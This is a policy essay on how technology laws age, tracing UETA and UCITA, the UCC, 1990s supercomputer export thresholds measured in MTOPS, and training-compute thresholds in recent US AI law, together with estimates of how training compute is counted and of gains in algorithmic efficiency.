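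The lawyers' association ACC counted 23 states that had enacted all or part of UETA by about the time E-SIGN took effect, and every state except New York has since adopted it. UETA could be short because it left difficult questions, such as how secure a signature must be, to others. Winn thought this was right because businesses and standards bodies could adapt their security faster than any legislature could.

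### Article 2B and UCITA

The same Conference took a very different approach to software. The Conference and the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, jointly sponsor the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model code of American commercial law. Article 2 covers sales of goods. Courts had applied it to computer programs in scores of cases, although a software company usually keeps the copyright and grants its customers only a licence.

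*Examining the Impact of the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA)* (Kinstlick, 2000) describes how the project grew. In 1991, a study committee proposed that the sponsors revise Article 2 to settle the status of software. The law professor Raymond Nimmer suggested a "hub" of general contract principles, with separate chapters for goods and licences. But in 1995 the Conference's executive committee overruled its drafting committee and accepted a software trade association's proposal for a separate article, which became draft Article 2B.

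The draft's most contested provisions concerned "shrinkwrap" licences, which customers can read only after they have paid and opened the box. A federal appeals court had enforced one in 1996, in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling a database from over 3,000 telephone directories, and sold a cheap version for non-commercial use only. Matthew Zeidenberg bought that version and offered the listings on a website for a fee. The trial court held that terms missing from the outside of the box did not bind him, but the appeals court reversed. Article 2B would have made the appeals court's rule the law in every state. Nimmer, by then the draft's principal author, acknowledged that nobody knew whether other federal appeals courts would follow it.

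The American Law Institute asked for substantial changes in 1997 and for a "fundamental revision" of the rules on assent in 1998. Kaner, who attended the drafting meetings from February 1996, reports in *Software Engineering and UCITA* (2000) that the committee made neither set of changes. The Institute withdrew in early 1999. According to Braucher's *The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA)* (2000), the sponsors had never before split over a UCC project. The Conference renamed the draft the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, or UCITA, and approved it alone in July 1999.

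Virginia and Maryland enacted UCITA in 2000. The film, publishing, music and telecommunications industries negotiated exemptions in Virginia, and insurers obtained a partial one in Maryland. The Conference then added industry exemptions to the uniform text but left out the consumer protections that Maryland's attorney general had won. The act had lost much of its intended coverage before it took effect anywhere.

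A software company could still try to apply the act in other states by choosing Maryland or Virginia law in its licences. Iowa responded in 2000 with a "bomb shelter" statute that gave such clauses no effect, and North Carolina and West Virginia followed. Vermont became the fourth state with such a law (Claims Journal, 2003). By August 2002 the Conference's president had conceded that states were not widely enacting UCITA (Insurance Journal, 2002).

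UCITA was meant to give all fifty states the same law, but only Maryland and Virginia enacted it, and four other states passed statutes against it. Even in Maryland and Virginia, companies tried to avoid it. Goldman (2007), in *UCC 2B/UCITA Resurrected*, wrote that his contracts with companies there always excluded it. He expected both states to repeal it, but neither has.

### Was the field immature, or the text unfair?

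Some critics thought the law was premature, while others thought it favoured vendors. Waiting would have helped with the first problem but not the second, because a law that favoured vendors would have been just as objectionable ten years later.

The ALA Washington Office (1999), which represents American libraries, reported that many lawyers thought courts were already adapting contract and copyright law to software well enough. Three Institute members who had worked on Article 2B declined to advise on UCITA. They wrote that the draft had given up the flexibility needed to keep up with rapid changes in technology and contracting.

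Kobayashi and Ribstein (1999), in *Uniformity, Choice of Law and Software Sales*, most clearly separate the objection to shrinkwrap terms from the objection to a uniform law. They defend enforceable shrinkwrap terms as efficient and unlikely to harm consumers, but oppose a uniform act because imposing one law on rapidly evolving transactions would probably do more harm than good. They would rather let the parties choose which state's law governs their contract, so that states compete to offer good rules.

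The complaint about bias had much wider support. Braucher objected that UCITA let companies withhold terms until after payment and shut down software remotely in some disputes. Attorneys general from 24 states opposed it or raised serious concerns. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission found that, with one exception, the drafters had not significantly addressed the staff's consumer concerns. Large business customers, including insurers and manufacturers, also objected. Nimmer defended the separate treatment of licences by arguing that they raise different commercial questions from sales of goods. That may be true, but it does not explain why the default terms so often favoured the licensor.

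UCITA probably failed more because it was biased than because its subject was new. The same Conference approved UETA in the same summer, on a subject at least as new, and legislatures readily adopted it. UETA attempted much less, so the comparison is imperfect, but it still makes UCITA weak evidence that an early code must fail.

UCITA's drafters struggled with definitions. The act defined a "computer" as any electronic device that accepts digital information and manipulates it by following instructions. That wording was unlikely to go out of date, but it covered many ordinary products with a chip in them. The drafters told courts in an official comment to use common sense, but Braucher pointed out that legislatures do not enact the comments.

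### How the Uniform Commercial Code has lasted

The UCC is the best American evidence that a code can survive technical change. Its sponsors first published it in 1952, and every state has since enacted all or most of it. In 1961 the sponsors set up a Permanent Editorial Board, whose experts monitor the code and recommend amendments. The board has no delegated power, so its amendments become law only in states whose legislatures pass them.

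The sponsors have made at least one serious mistake about technology. In the late 1960s, Wall Street could barely handle the volume of paper share certificates. When the sponsors revised Article 8, on investment securities, in 1977, they expected each company to replace its certificates with an electronic register of shareholders. Instead, brokers and banks left the certificates in central depositories and recorded their customers' holdings in their own accounts. The sponsors did not rewrite the article to fit that system until 1994, and the states adopted the new version within a few years.

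The UCC's sponsors waited until 2022 to approve rules for digital assets such as bitcoin. The existing rules on possession were written for physical things, so a lender who took bitcoin as security could not be sure that no one had an earlier claim to it. The 2022 amendments included a new Article 12, on "controllable electronic records", which protects a good-faith buyer who pays for such a record and gains control of it without notice of a competing claim.

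Article 12 defines control by what a person can do. The holder must be able to enjoy substantially all the benefit of the record, have the exclusive power to stop others from doing so and to transfer control, and be able to show that it has these powers. The definition does not mention blockchains, so it could cover a technology that replaces them. The drafters finished over a decade after people began trading bitcoin, though more than half of the states had enacted the amendments by the end of 2025.

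The sponsors fared much worse with Article 2. They approved amendments in 2002 and 2003, more than ten years after the project began (Graynor, 2004, *A Guide to the Proposed Amendments to Article 2A*). No state enacted them, and the sponsors withdrew them in 2011. Courts still decide many software disputes under 1950s rules on the sale of goods.

A standing body can therefore keep a code coherent and correct its mistakes, provided that the main commercial interests agree and the corrections are not urgent. Frontier AI law is unlikely to meet either condition. At the growth rate given in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the training computation of the largest models would double about 34 times in the seventeen years it took to repair Article 8.

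### The debate over technology-neutral rules

Utah's experience made technology-neutral drafting look like common sense. *Legislating Market Winners* (Biddle, 1997) had recommended a similar approach while digital signature laws were still spreading. It argued that legislatures should abandon laws that imposed one model of electronic commerce and instead remove specific, well-defined barriers.

In *Washington's Electronic Authentication Act*, Melling replied that a digital signature law need not pick winners if its provisions are default rules, which the parties can replace by contract. Washington's statute was his model. Utah's act was less flexible, because users could not contract out of their duty to compensate a certification authority for losses caused by their own false statements. Default rules are of little use in safety law, because a developer and its customer should not be able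 to waive a duty that protects everyone else.

The law professor Paul Ohm argued the opposite in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010). He argued that a neutral law extends the government's powers to each new technology without legislators considering whether the old balance between policing and privacy still makes sense. A law that names a technology goes out of date, so the legislature has to return to it and decide again, much as it would if the law had an expiry date. Specific wording also leaves judges and officials less room to stretch a statute.

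Congress has updated some obsolete provisions of American surveillance law but not others. A 1986 statute on devices that record dialled numbers referred to telephone lines, and Congress extended it to the internet in 2001. Another 1986 statute gave emails less protection once they had been in storage for more than 180 days, a distinction that made some sense when storage was expensive and people rarely left messages on a server. It was obsolete by the 2010s. The House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to remove it, but the Senate never passed the bill.

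A legislature revises an obsolete law only if somebody with enough influence wants it changed. The police had a strong reason to ask for the 2001 amendment, since the old wording limited their powers. Almost nobody had a reason to press for repeal in Utah, because the act was easy to ignore.

If a compute threshold covered ordinary models, their developers would complain, and legislators would probably hear about it soon. If it missed a dangerous model, the developer would have no reason to ask for a stricter law, and the public might not know. Ohm's mechanism would therefore correct the first error but not the second, which matters more for safety.

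Neutral wording would not fully solve this problem either. UETA could remain neutral because it mostly stops courts from rejecting documents for being electronic, and a broad definition does little harm in a law that only grants permission. Frontier AI laws impose duties, so their scope has to be precise. A statute could define the models it covers by what they can do, such as give expert-level help with a biological weapon, but the legislature would then have to decide who must test each model for that ability.

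## Export controls on supercomputers

Compute thresholds in AI law have a close precedent in American export control. In the 1990s the United States used a single performance number to decide which computers companies could sell freely to about fifty countries, including China and Russia. Presidents raised the limits nearly a thousandfold in seven revisions between 1993 and early 2002, and ordinary commercial machines kept reaching the new limits. In 2006 officials also replaced the unit of measurement.

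### What MTOPS measured

The controls rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by Congress's auditing arm, the GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), notes that a machine's rating did not give its actual performance on a particular task.

MTOPS was thus a measure of speed, whereas AI laws such as SB 53 set thresholds for the total operations in a training run, however long it takes. A computer rated at 2,000 MTOPS performs two billion operations a second at best, and would need about 1.6 billion years to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A buyer could evade a speed limit by linking many slow machines, but doing so wouldn't reduce the total operations in a training run.

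The main fear was that foreign governments would use fast computers to develop nuclear weapons. The U.S. House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* (1999) judged that China was already doing so. It said that machines of 2,000 MTOPS or more could help design warheads but were not necessary. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) points out that the first atomic bombs were designed with slide rules, so no MTOPS figure marked the point at which a bomb became possible. Fast computers are more useful for refining weapons, and they let a country with existing test data run fewer tests.

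### The act of 1997

From 1996, the Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Tier 3 contained 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters needed a licence to sell a computer above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer there, or above 2,000 MTOPS to a military one. Companies largely had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military. Russia reportedly evaded the rules to obtain sixteen IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory.

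The U.S. Congress tightened these rules in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998, enacted on 18 November 1997. Section 1211 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. The department had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The exporter needed a licence only if any of the five agencies objected in writing within ten days.

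Some senators thought even this went too far. Grams (1997), in *DOD Authorization Bill Conference Report*, complained that the government had freed these mid-level machines from control only two years earlier. In July the Senate had voted 72 to 27 for his alternative, a study of the risks. The final act included both the study and the new controls, and rules from the Bureau of Export Administration (1998) put the controls into force the following February.

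The act covered exports to the countries that were in Tier 3 on 10 June 1997. The President could add a country to the list, or remove one 120 days after sending Congress a justification. He could not remove nuclear-weapon states outside NATO, which included Russia and China, or certain countries that had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Section 1211 also let the President set a new performance level after consulting the same agencies. He had to report to four congressional committees on whether other countries could supply such computers, all the computers' potential military uses, and how those uses would affect national security. The new level took effect 180 days later without needing Congress's approval, so legislators who disagreed would have had to pass a law to stop it.

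This delegated power did not cover every provision that used the number. Section 1213 required officials to check each exported computer above 2,000 MTOPS after delivery, with no provision for raising that level. If the President had raised the notification threshold, officials would still have had to inspect machines that no longer required notice. Congress corrected this in October 1999. A smaller mistake lasted longer. The export regulations exempted some computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a separate duty to notify Congress, and officials "repeatedly overlooked" that figure when they raised the others, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). By the time they removed it, no computer that slow was still under national security controls. Both mistakes support the codifiers' argument for defining a term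 once and having every other provision refer to that definition.

### How the market overtook the thresholds

The table combines dates and levels from the GAO reports, McLoughlin and Fergusson, and the 2006 rule. From 1996, the levels are for Tier 3. The machines in the last column had reached the threshold or were expected to come close to it.

| Announced | Threshold | Commercial machines |
|---|---|---|
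| 1992 | 195 MTOPS, licence | Supercomputers |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS, licence | – |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS, licence for military buyers; 7,000 for civilian buyers | Eight-processor Pentium III Xeon computer, 1999 (8,983) |
| November 1997 | 2,000 MTOPS, notification | AMD Athlon processor, 1999 (2,130); Motorola G4 processor in Apple's Power Mac, 1999 (2,469) |
| July 1999 | 6,500 MTOPS, notification and military licence, from January 2000; 12,300, civilian licence, at once | Four- and eight-processor Pentium III Xeon computers, expected July 2000 (6,250 and 12,251) |
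| February 2000 | 12,500 MTOPS, notification, from August 2000; 20,000, civilian licence | Four-processor computer, expected autumn 2000 (about 24,000) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS, licence, at once; notification from February 2001 | Eight-processor computer, expected early 2001 (26,000) |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS, licence | – |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS, licence, from March 2002 | 32-processor Itanium server (about 190,000) |
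| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, licence | – |

Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop computer exceeded the notification threshold in 1999. Its 400 MHz processor was rated at 2,469 MTOPS, compared with 1,710 for a 733 MHz Pentium III, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). Freethink's *When the Mac was a "munition"* recounts that Apple ran a television advertisement in which tanks surrounded the G4 and the narrator called Pentium PCs "harmless". Steve Jobs said the government prohibited Apple from exporting the machine to over 50 nations. This was an exaggeration for Tier 3 countries, where Apple could ship to a civilian customer if no agency objected within ten days. From November 1997 to August 1999, the government approved the export of 4,092 computers above the existing control levels to Tier 3 countries, and only 141 of them required a licence.

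President Clinton had announced a higher notification threshold in July 1999, but the waiting period kept it from taking effect until the following January. Commerce Department regulations set the licence thresholds, so he could raise the civilian one at once. From the end of August 2000, exporters needed a licence only above 28,000 MTOPS, but until February 2001 they still had to give notice of anything above 12,500. On 30 October 2000 Congress cut the waiting period for future changes from 180 days to 60, as the amended text in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* shows.

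Officials chose the new levels mainly by forecasting what computer makers would soon sell in bulk. They set the August 2000 threshold just above the rating of an eight-processor machine due early the next year. The forecasts came from industry and could be wrong. An industry coalition asked for the 2002 increase, and the President's report to Congress named ten companies that would soon make 32-processor Itanium servers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that by May only one of them, Unisys, was making them. The Commerce Department replied that it had reviewed the market thoroughly, but gave the auditors no documents to show it.

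The President's reports were weaker still on military uses. The August 2000 report covered only 22 of the 172 known military applications that ran on computers up to the new threshold. GAO criticised the justifications in 1999, 2000 and 2002, but the thresholds still rose. The act required the President to deliver a report before a new threshold could take effect, but it had no mechanism for rejecting a bad one.

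In the July 1999 report, the administration conceded that no limit could exclude every significant military use. It raised the thresholds because it thought the machines had become too common to control. Defense Department data later showed that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 per cent of the department's military computing needs. A 2001 government study had found that an effective performance of only 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. The threshold rose as faster computers became common, but a 10,000 MTOPS machine was no less useful to a weapons designer than before.

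### Why the measure stopped working

GAO's *Export Controls* (December 2000) reported that government experts and the computer industry agreed that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure. The rating depended heavily on a processor's clock rate. It left out how quickly a machine could fetch data from memory and how well its parts were connected, both of which affect how fast it solves real problems. Experts who met in December 1997 had found that delivered performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two, and they expected the gap to grow.

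Clusters were a bigger problem because the controls applied to individual machines, and engineers could link many uncontrolled ones and divide a calculation among them. By 1999 people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the limit GAO was reviewing. One cluster in GAO's report was at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country. Lawrence Livermore, a government weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security".

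Officials disagreed about how much clusters mattered. The State Department took them as proof that nobody could control high-performance computing any longer. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster was not comparable to a stand-alone machine, and GAO noted that clusters without a manufacturer's software took a lot of manual work to run. If the Defense Department was right, the controls still had some value, but MTOPS was an even worse measure, since a cluster and a supercomputer with the same rating were not equally useful.

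The rating formula also counted calculations on short numbers, which cheap processors had begun to perform in large quantities for multimedia. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, this could overstate a computer's capacity for scientific work by up to a factor of two. The rule was meant to single out the most dangerous machines, but it treated them much like collections of office computers. The formula arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were more important for national security.

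### Replacing the metric

Changing the metric was legally harder than changing the number, because section 1211 referred to a new "composite theoretical performance level", which was measured in MTOPS. In July 2002 Commerce Secretary Donald Evans told GAO that replacing or eliminating MTOPS would require "statutory change". President Clinton had recommended repealing the 1997 provisions as he left office in January 2001, but the House rejected repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

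The change eventually came in December 2005, when the 40 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary forum through which the United States coordinates these controls with other countries, agreed to use adjusted peak performance. This is measured in weighted teraflops (trillions of FLOPs per second). The new formula counts only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long, and multiplies the peak rate by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for others. A vector machine therefore crossed the threshold of 0.75 weighted teraflops at about 0.83 trillion calculations a second, and other machines crossed it at 2.5 trillion.

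President Bush sent Congress a report under section 1211 on 3 February 2006, and the new rule took effect on 24 April. Congress had not passed the statutory change that Evans had called necessary. Instead, the administration used a power to set a new level and changed the unit at the same time. McLoughlin and Fergusson had written in January 2006 that the change might need congressional approval, and the wording of section 1211 makes their doubt reasonable. Section 1211 still refers to MTOPS, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (2007) removed the term from the last of its regulations that used it. In June 2016 the President used the same reporting procedure to raise the level under the new metric, according to Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*.

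By 2006 the controls affected very few sales. The bureau expected the new metric to cut licence applications for high-performance computers by about 90 per cent, or six applications, over six months.

### An outdated number and an outdated metric

Computers had become faster, so an outdated limit meant for unusual machines now covered the G4, a desktop. A power to change the limit can fix this, and how quickly it does so depends largely on the procedure. Under the 1997 act, a change initially took six months from the date the President sent his report, and an amendment later cut this to two months.

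An outdated metric is harder to fix than an outdated threshold. Suppose a vector supercomputer and a much less useful cluster were both rated at 30,000 MTOPS. Any MTOPS limit would cover both or neither. Officials need the power to measure something else, or at least to add a second test.

They also need something better to measure. A study for the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor benchmark, more than ten years before the government replaced it. The statute was only part of the reason for the delay. From 1999, experts proposed alternatives ranging from counting processors to measuring memory and connections, but all were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is right to support a power to change the metric, but such a power would not have settled the technical disagreement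 over MTOPS.

Even a good metric could not have kept ordinary computers from becoming useful to weapons designers. By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, around the level the 2001 study had described as useful to China's nuclear programme. The United States would have had to control exports of ordinary desktops to keep that much computing power away from a foreign weapons laboratory.

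## The compute threshold in AI law since 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was the first legal instrument to use a training compute threshold, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. It required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The figure was to apply only until the Commerce Department wrote a better test. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislators had already borrowed the number, and three states have since put it into their statutes.

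### Two definitions in one order

The order regulated "dual-use foundation models" and defined the term twice. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, quotes both versions. The first described a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that performs very well at seriously dangerous tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with such abilities counted even if its developer had added safeguards against their use.

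A developer can't tell whether a model fits that description until it has built and tested the model. The order therefore required the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for the reporting duties and update them regularly. Until it did, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The department could have chosen a different metric, whereas the 1997 export control act had not clearly let the President replace MTOPS.

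No model on the market had reached 10²⁶ operations at the time, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) notes. The think tank finds no strong technical basis for the figure. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, about a fifth of the threshold.

The Treasury uses different compute thresholds to regulate American investment in Chinese AI companies. Its rule, in force since 2 January 2025, prohibits certain deals involving systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and requires notice of others above 10²³. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), point out that American and European regulators chose different thresholds without explaining either.

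### From a capability test to a cost test

California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, began with the same threshold. The version that the state senate passed in May covered models that met the 10²⁶ threshold. It also covered models trained with enough computation that they could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10²⁶ model "in 2024" on commonly used benchmarks. As training methods improved, models trained with less and less computation would reach the 2024 standard, and the law would cover them too.

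The second test would have been awkward to apply. The first model known to have passed 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, so no public 2024 model could have served as the standard. Developers would have had to estimate a hypothetical model's scores. Benchmarks also distinguish less well between models as scores approach full marks, so the comparison would have become harder each year.

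Critics said the bill would stifle innovation, and the state assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version dropped the capability test and added a cost test. To be covered, a model had to both take more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, at average cloud computing prices when training started. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted separately if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could set new compute figures by regulation, but only the legislature could change the dollar amounts.

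At first the cost test would have excluded nobody, because training with 10²⁶ operations cost more than $100 million. But Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023. If $100 million had bought exactly 10²⁶ operations in 2024, at that rate it would buy about 7 × 10²⁶ in 2029. A model trained with an amount of computation between those two figures would have been covered by the law in 2024 but not in 2029. The agency could not have fixed this by lowering the compute threshold, because the model would still have cost less than $100 million to train.

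Changing "or" to "and" therefore reversed how the law's coverage would change over time. The May version would have covered more models as algorithms improved, while the final version would have exempted more of them as hardware got cheaper.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, partly because, he argued, smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which is open to the same objection. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, left out the earlier bill's capability and cost tests, and reserved the heaviest duties for developers with high revenue. New York's legislators first combined the same threshold with a $100 million cost test and a provision on models derived from larger ones, then dropped the test and the provision in March 2026.

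### How to count the operations

Two numbers are enough for a rough estimate of a language model's training compute: its parameters and the tokens it was trained on. A token is a word or part of a word. To process one token, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations per parameter for every token:

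training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which is about this size. Both figures are above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ but well below California's threshold of 10²⁶. With the same data, a model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach California's threshold. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the parameters in use.

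The other method calculates compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one NVIDIA A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that speed, about 10,000 A100s would take a year to reach 10²⁶ operations.

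Chips run well below their top speed in practice, and estimates of the share they reach are partly guesswork. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two models made by further training existing ones, gives 4.6 × 10²³ operations for the larger. The developers based that figure on the share they measured on the smaller model. Assuming 30 per cent instead would have given less than half as many operations. Neither figure is near a legal threshold, but a factor of two could decide whether a law covers a model trained with roughly 10²⁶ operations.

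There is also no agreed standard for which computation to include. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The EU counts all computation meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler preferred to count only pre-training. They wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to that total, and at most about 14 per cent in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model.

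### More models cross the line

Since 2020 the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, according to *Trends in AI*. That is somewhat faster than the doubling every six months in older estimates. Each year companies spend about 3.5 times as much on training as the year before, and each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation. At this rate, today's largest training run will have used a fifth as much computation as the largest run a year from now, and less than a hundredth as much as the largest in three years.

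Two forecasts from 2025 estimate how many models will cross the legal thresholds. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) used Epoch AI's database of notable models to work out how each year's releases were distributed by training compute. They then simulated releases up to 2028 and counted the models above each threshold.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of each year's largest training run from investment, hardware prices and training time. It then uses the pattern seen since 2010 to estimate how far the year's other models fall below that run. The median scenario extends past trends and assumes a $200 billion computing cluster by 2030. In the conservative scenario investment levels off at $30 billion, and in the aggressive one it reaches about $1 trillion.

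| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁵ | End of 2028 | – | 103–306 (90% interval) |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁶ | End of 2028 | – | 45–148 (90% interval) |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | Start of 2027 | About 30 | About 10–80 (scenarios) |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | 2030 | 235 | 61–528 (scenarios) |

Epoch AI's figures are probably too low for a regulator's purposes, because Epoch includes only models notable enough for its database and counts several versions built on one pre-training run as a single model. In May 2025 it knew of at least 324 models likely trained with more than 10²³ operations, but considered only 156 of them notable.

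Actual counts are well below the forecasts. Epoch AI's model-by-model list, which ends with models from mid-2025, has 33 above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might be. Only two on the list have estimates above 10²⁶: Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. Reaching Kumar and Manning's lower bound for 10²⁵ would take another 70 models by the end of 2028, or about 20 a year, which looks easy. Epoch AI's forecast of about ten models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2026 is harder to check. The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶.

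Secrecy accounts for part of the gap. Developers revealed so little about eight of the 33 models that Epoch AI gives no figure for them and judges only that they are above 10²⁵. For others, it estimates compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. It puts Claude Opus 4 between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶, so outsiders cannot tell whether that model would meet California's definition. Kumar and Manning's forecast uses the same kind of data, and its intervals cannot correct for models known only to their developers.

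### Equal capability falls below it

Better algorithms and better data let developers reach the same capability with less computation. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations takes about 3.7 × 10²⁴ (10²⁶ ÷ 3³) three years later. A model with that capability would then be far below California's threshold and below the EU's.

The assumption of tripling comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the required compute halves every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also relies on a 2024 study, for a range of two- to sixfold a year.

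Newer estimates are mostly higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports about sixfold a year for modern models. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of two- to fiftyfold. His figure includes post-training, the stages after pre-training, which older estimates mostly missed. The table applies each rate to a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

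| Estimate | Yearly gain | Operations needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, low end | 2× | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 study | 2.7× | 5.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Tripling | 3× | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| *From AGI to ASI* | 6× | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| Ho, best guess | 10× | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| Ho, high end | 50× | 8.0 × 10²⁰ |

Ho's best guess implies that a capability that first appears at 10²⁶ operations would be within the training budgets of hundreds of developers three years later. The high end of Ho's range is hard to believe, since it implies that 8 × 10²⁰ operations would then be enough, which is about four A100 chips running for a week.

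Ho himself calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Analysts must know each model's training compute, capability and release date, and companies often keep the compute secret. Because there are few models to compare, the results depend heavily on the method. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute yet used to reach each level of capability and averages the resulting trends, using subjective weights. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar approach and found yearly reductions in compute from twofold to four-hundredfold, with a median of about tenfold, but it describes the method as "quite unreliable".

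A rate measured at the frontier may not hold for small training runs either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, a new model architecture and a better balance between model size and data. Both helped more as training runs got larger. If that is generally true, a developer with a thousandth of the frontier budget gains less from each advance, and the lower rows of the table overstate how far the requirement falls. But the experiments behind this finding used at most 10¹⁸ operations and the results were extrapolated to 10²³, so the finding needs testing at larger scales.

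Even at the slowest rate in the table, the requirement falls from 10²⁶ to about an eighth of that in three years, a large drop given that only a new statute can change the threshold.

The two kinds of ageing call for opposite corrections. Epoch AI argues that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulators must lower the threshold if a catastrophically dangerous model can be trained with less computation. It adds that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough. No single threshold can keep both the regulator's workload and the danger constant. American officials faced the same choice with MTOPS and raised the limits every time.

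### Why training compute predicts less than it did

When European legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute, and more pre-training reliably produced a more capable model. An Epoch AI article co-written with people from Google DeepMind describes how that link has weakened.

One reason is distillation, which trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. The usual count covers only the student's training, not the teacher's, which produced most of the ability. Artificial training data raises a similar problem. Generating it made up about a quarter of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4. The EU would count that computation, but the 2023 order did not.

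Reinforcement learning is a larger change. A model attempts tasks, and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Developers have used it since 2024 to teach models to reason at length before answering. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on a test of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o1, which was probably built on GPT-4o, scored 77 per cent. The additional training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. According to the article, the same amount of extra pre-training would hardly have changed the score, yet a compute threshold counts operations from both kinds of training equally.

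Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If both findings are right, GPT-5, one of the most capable models of its time, was below the 10²⁶ threshold that California enacted the month after its release. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse the decline, so it may have been temporary.

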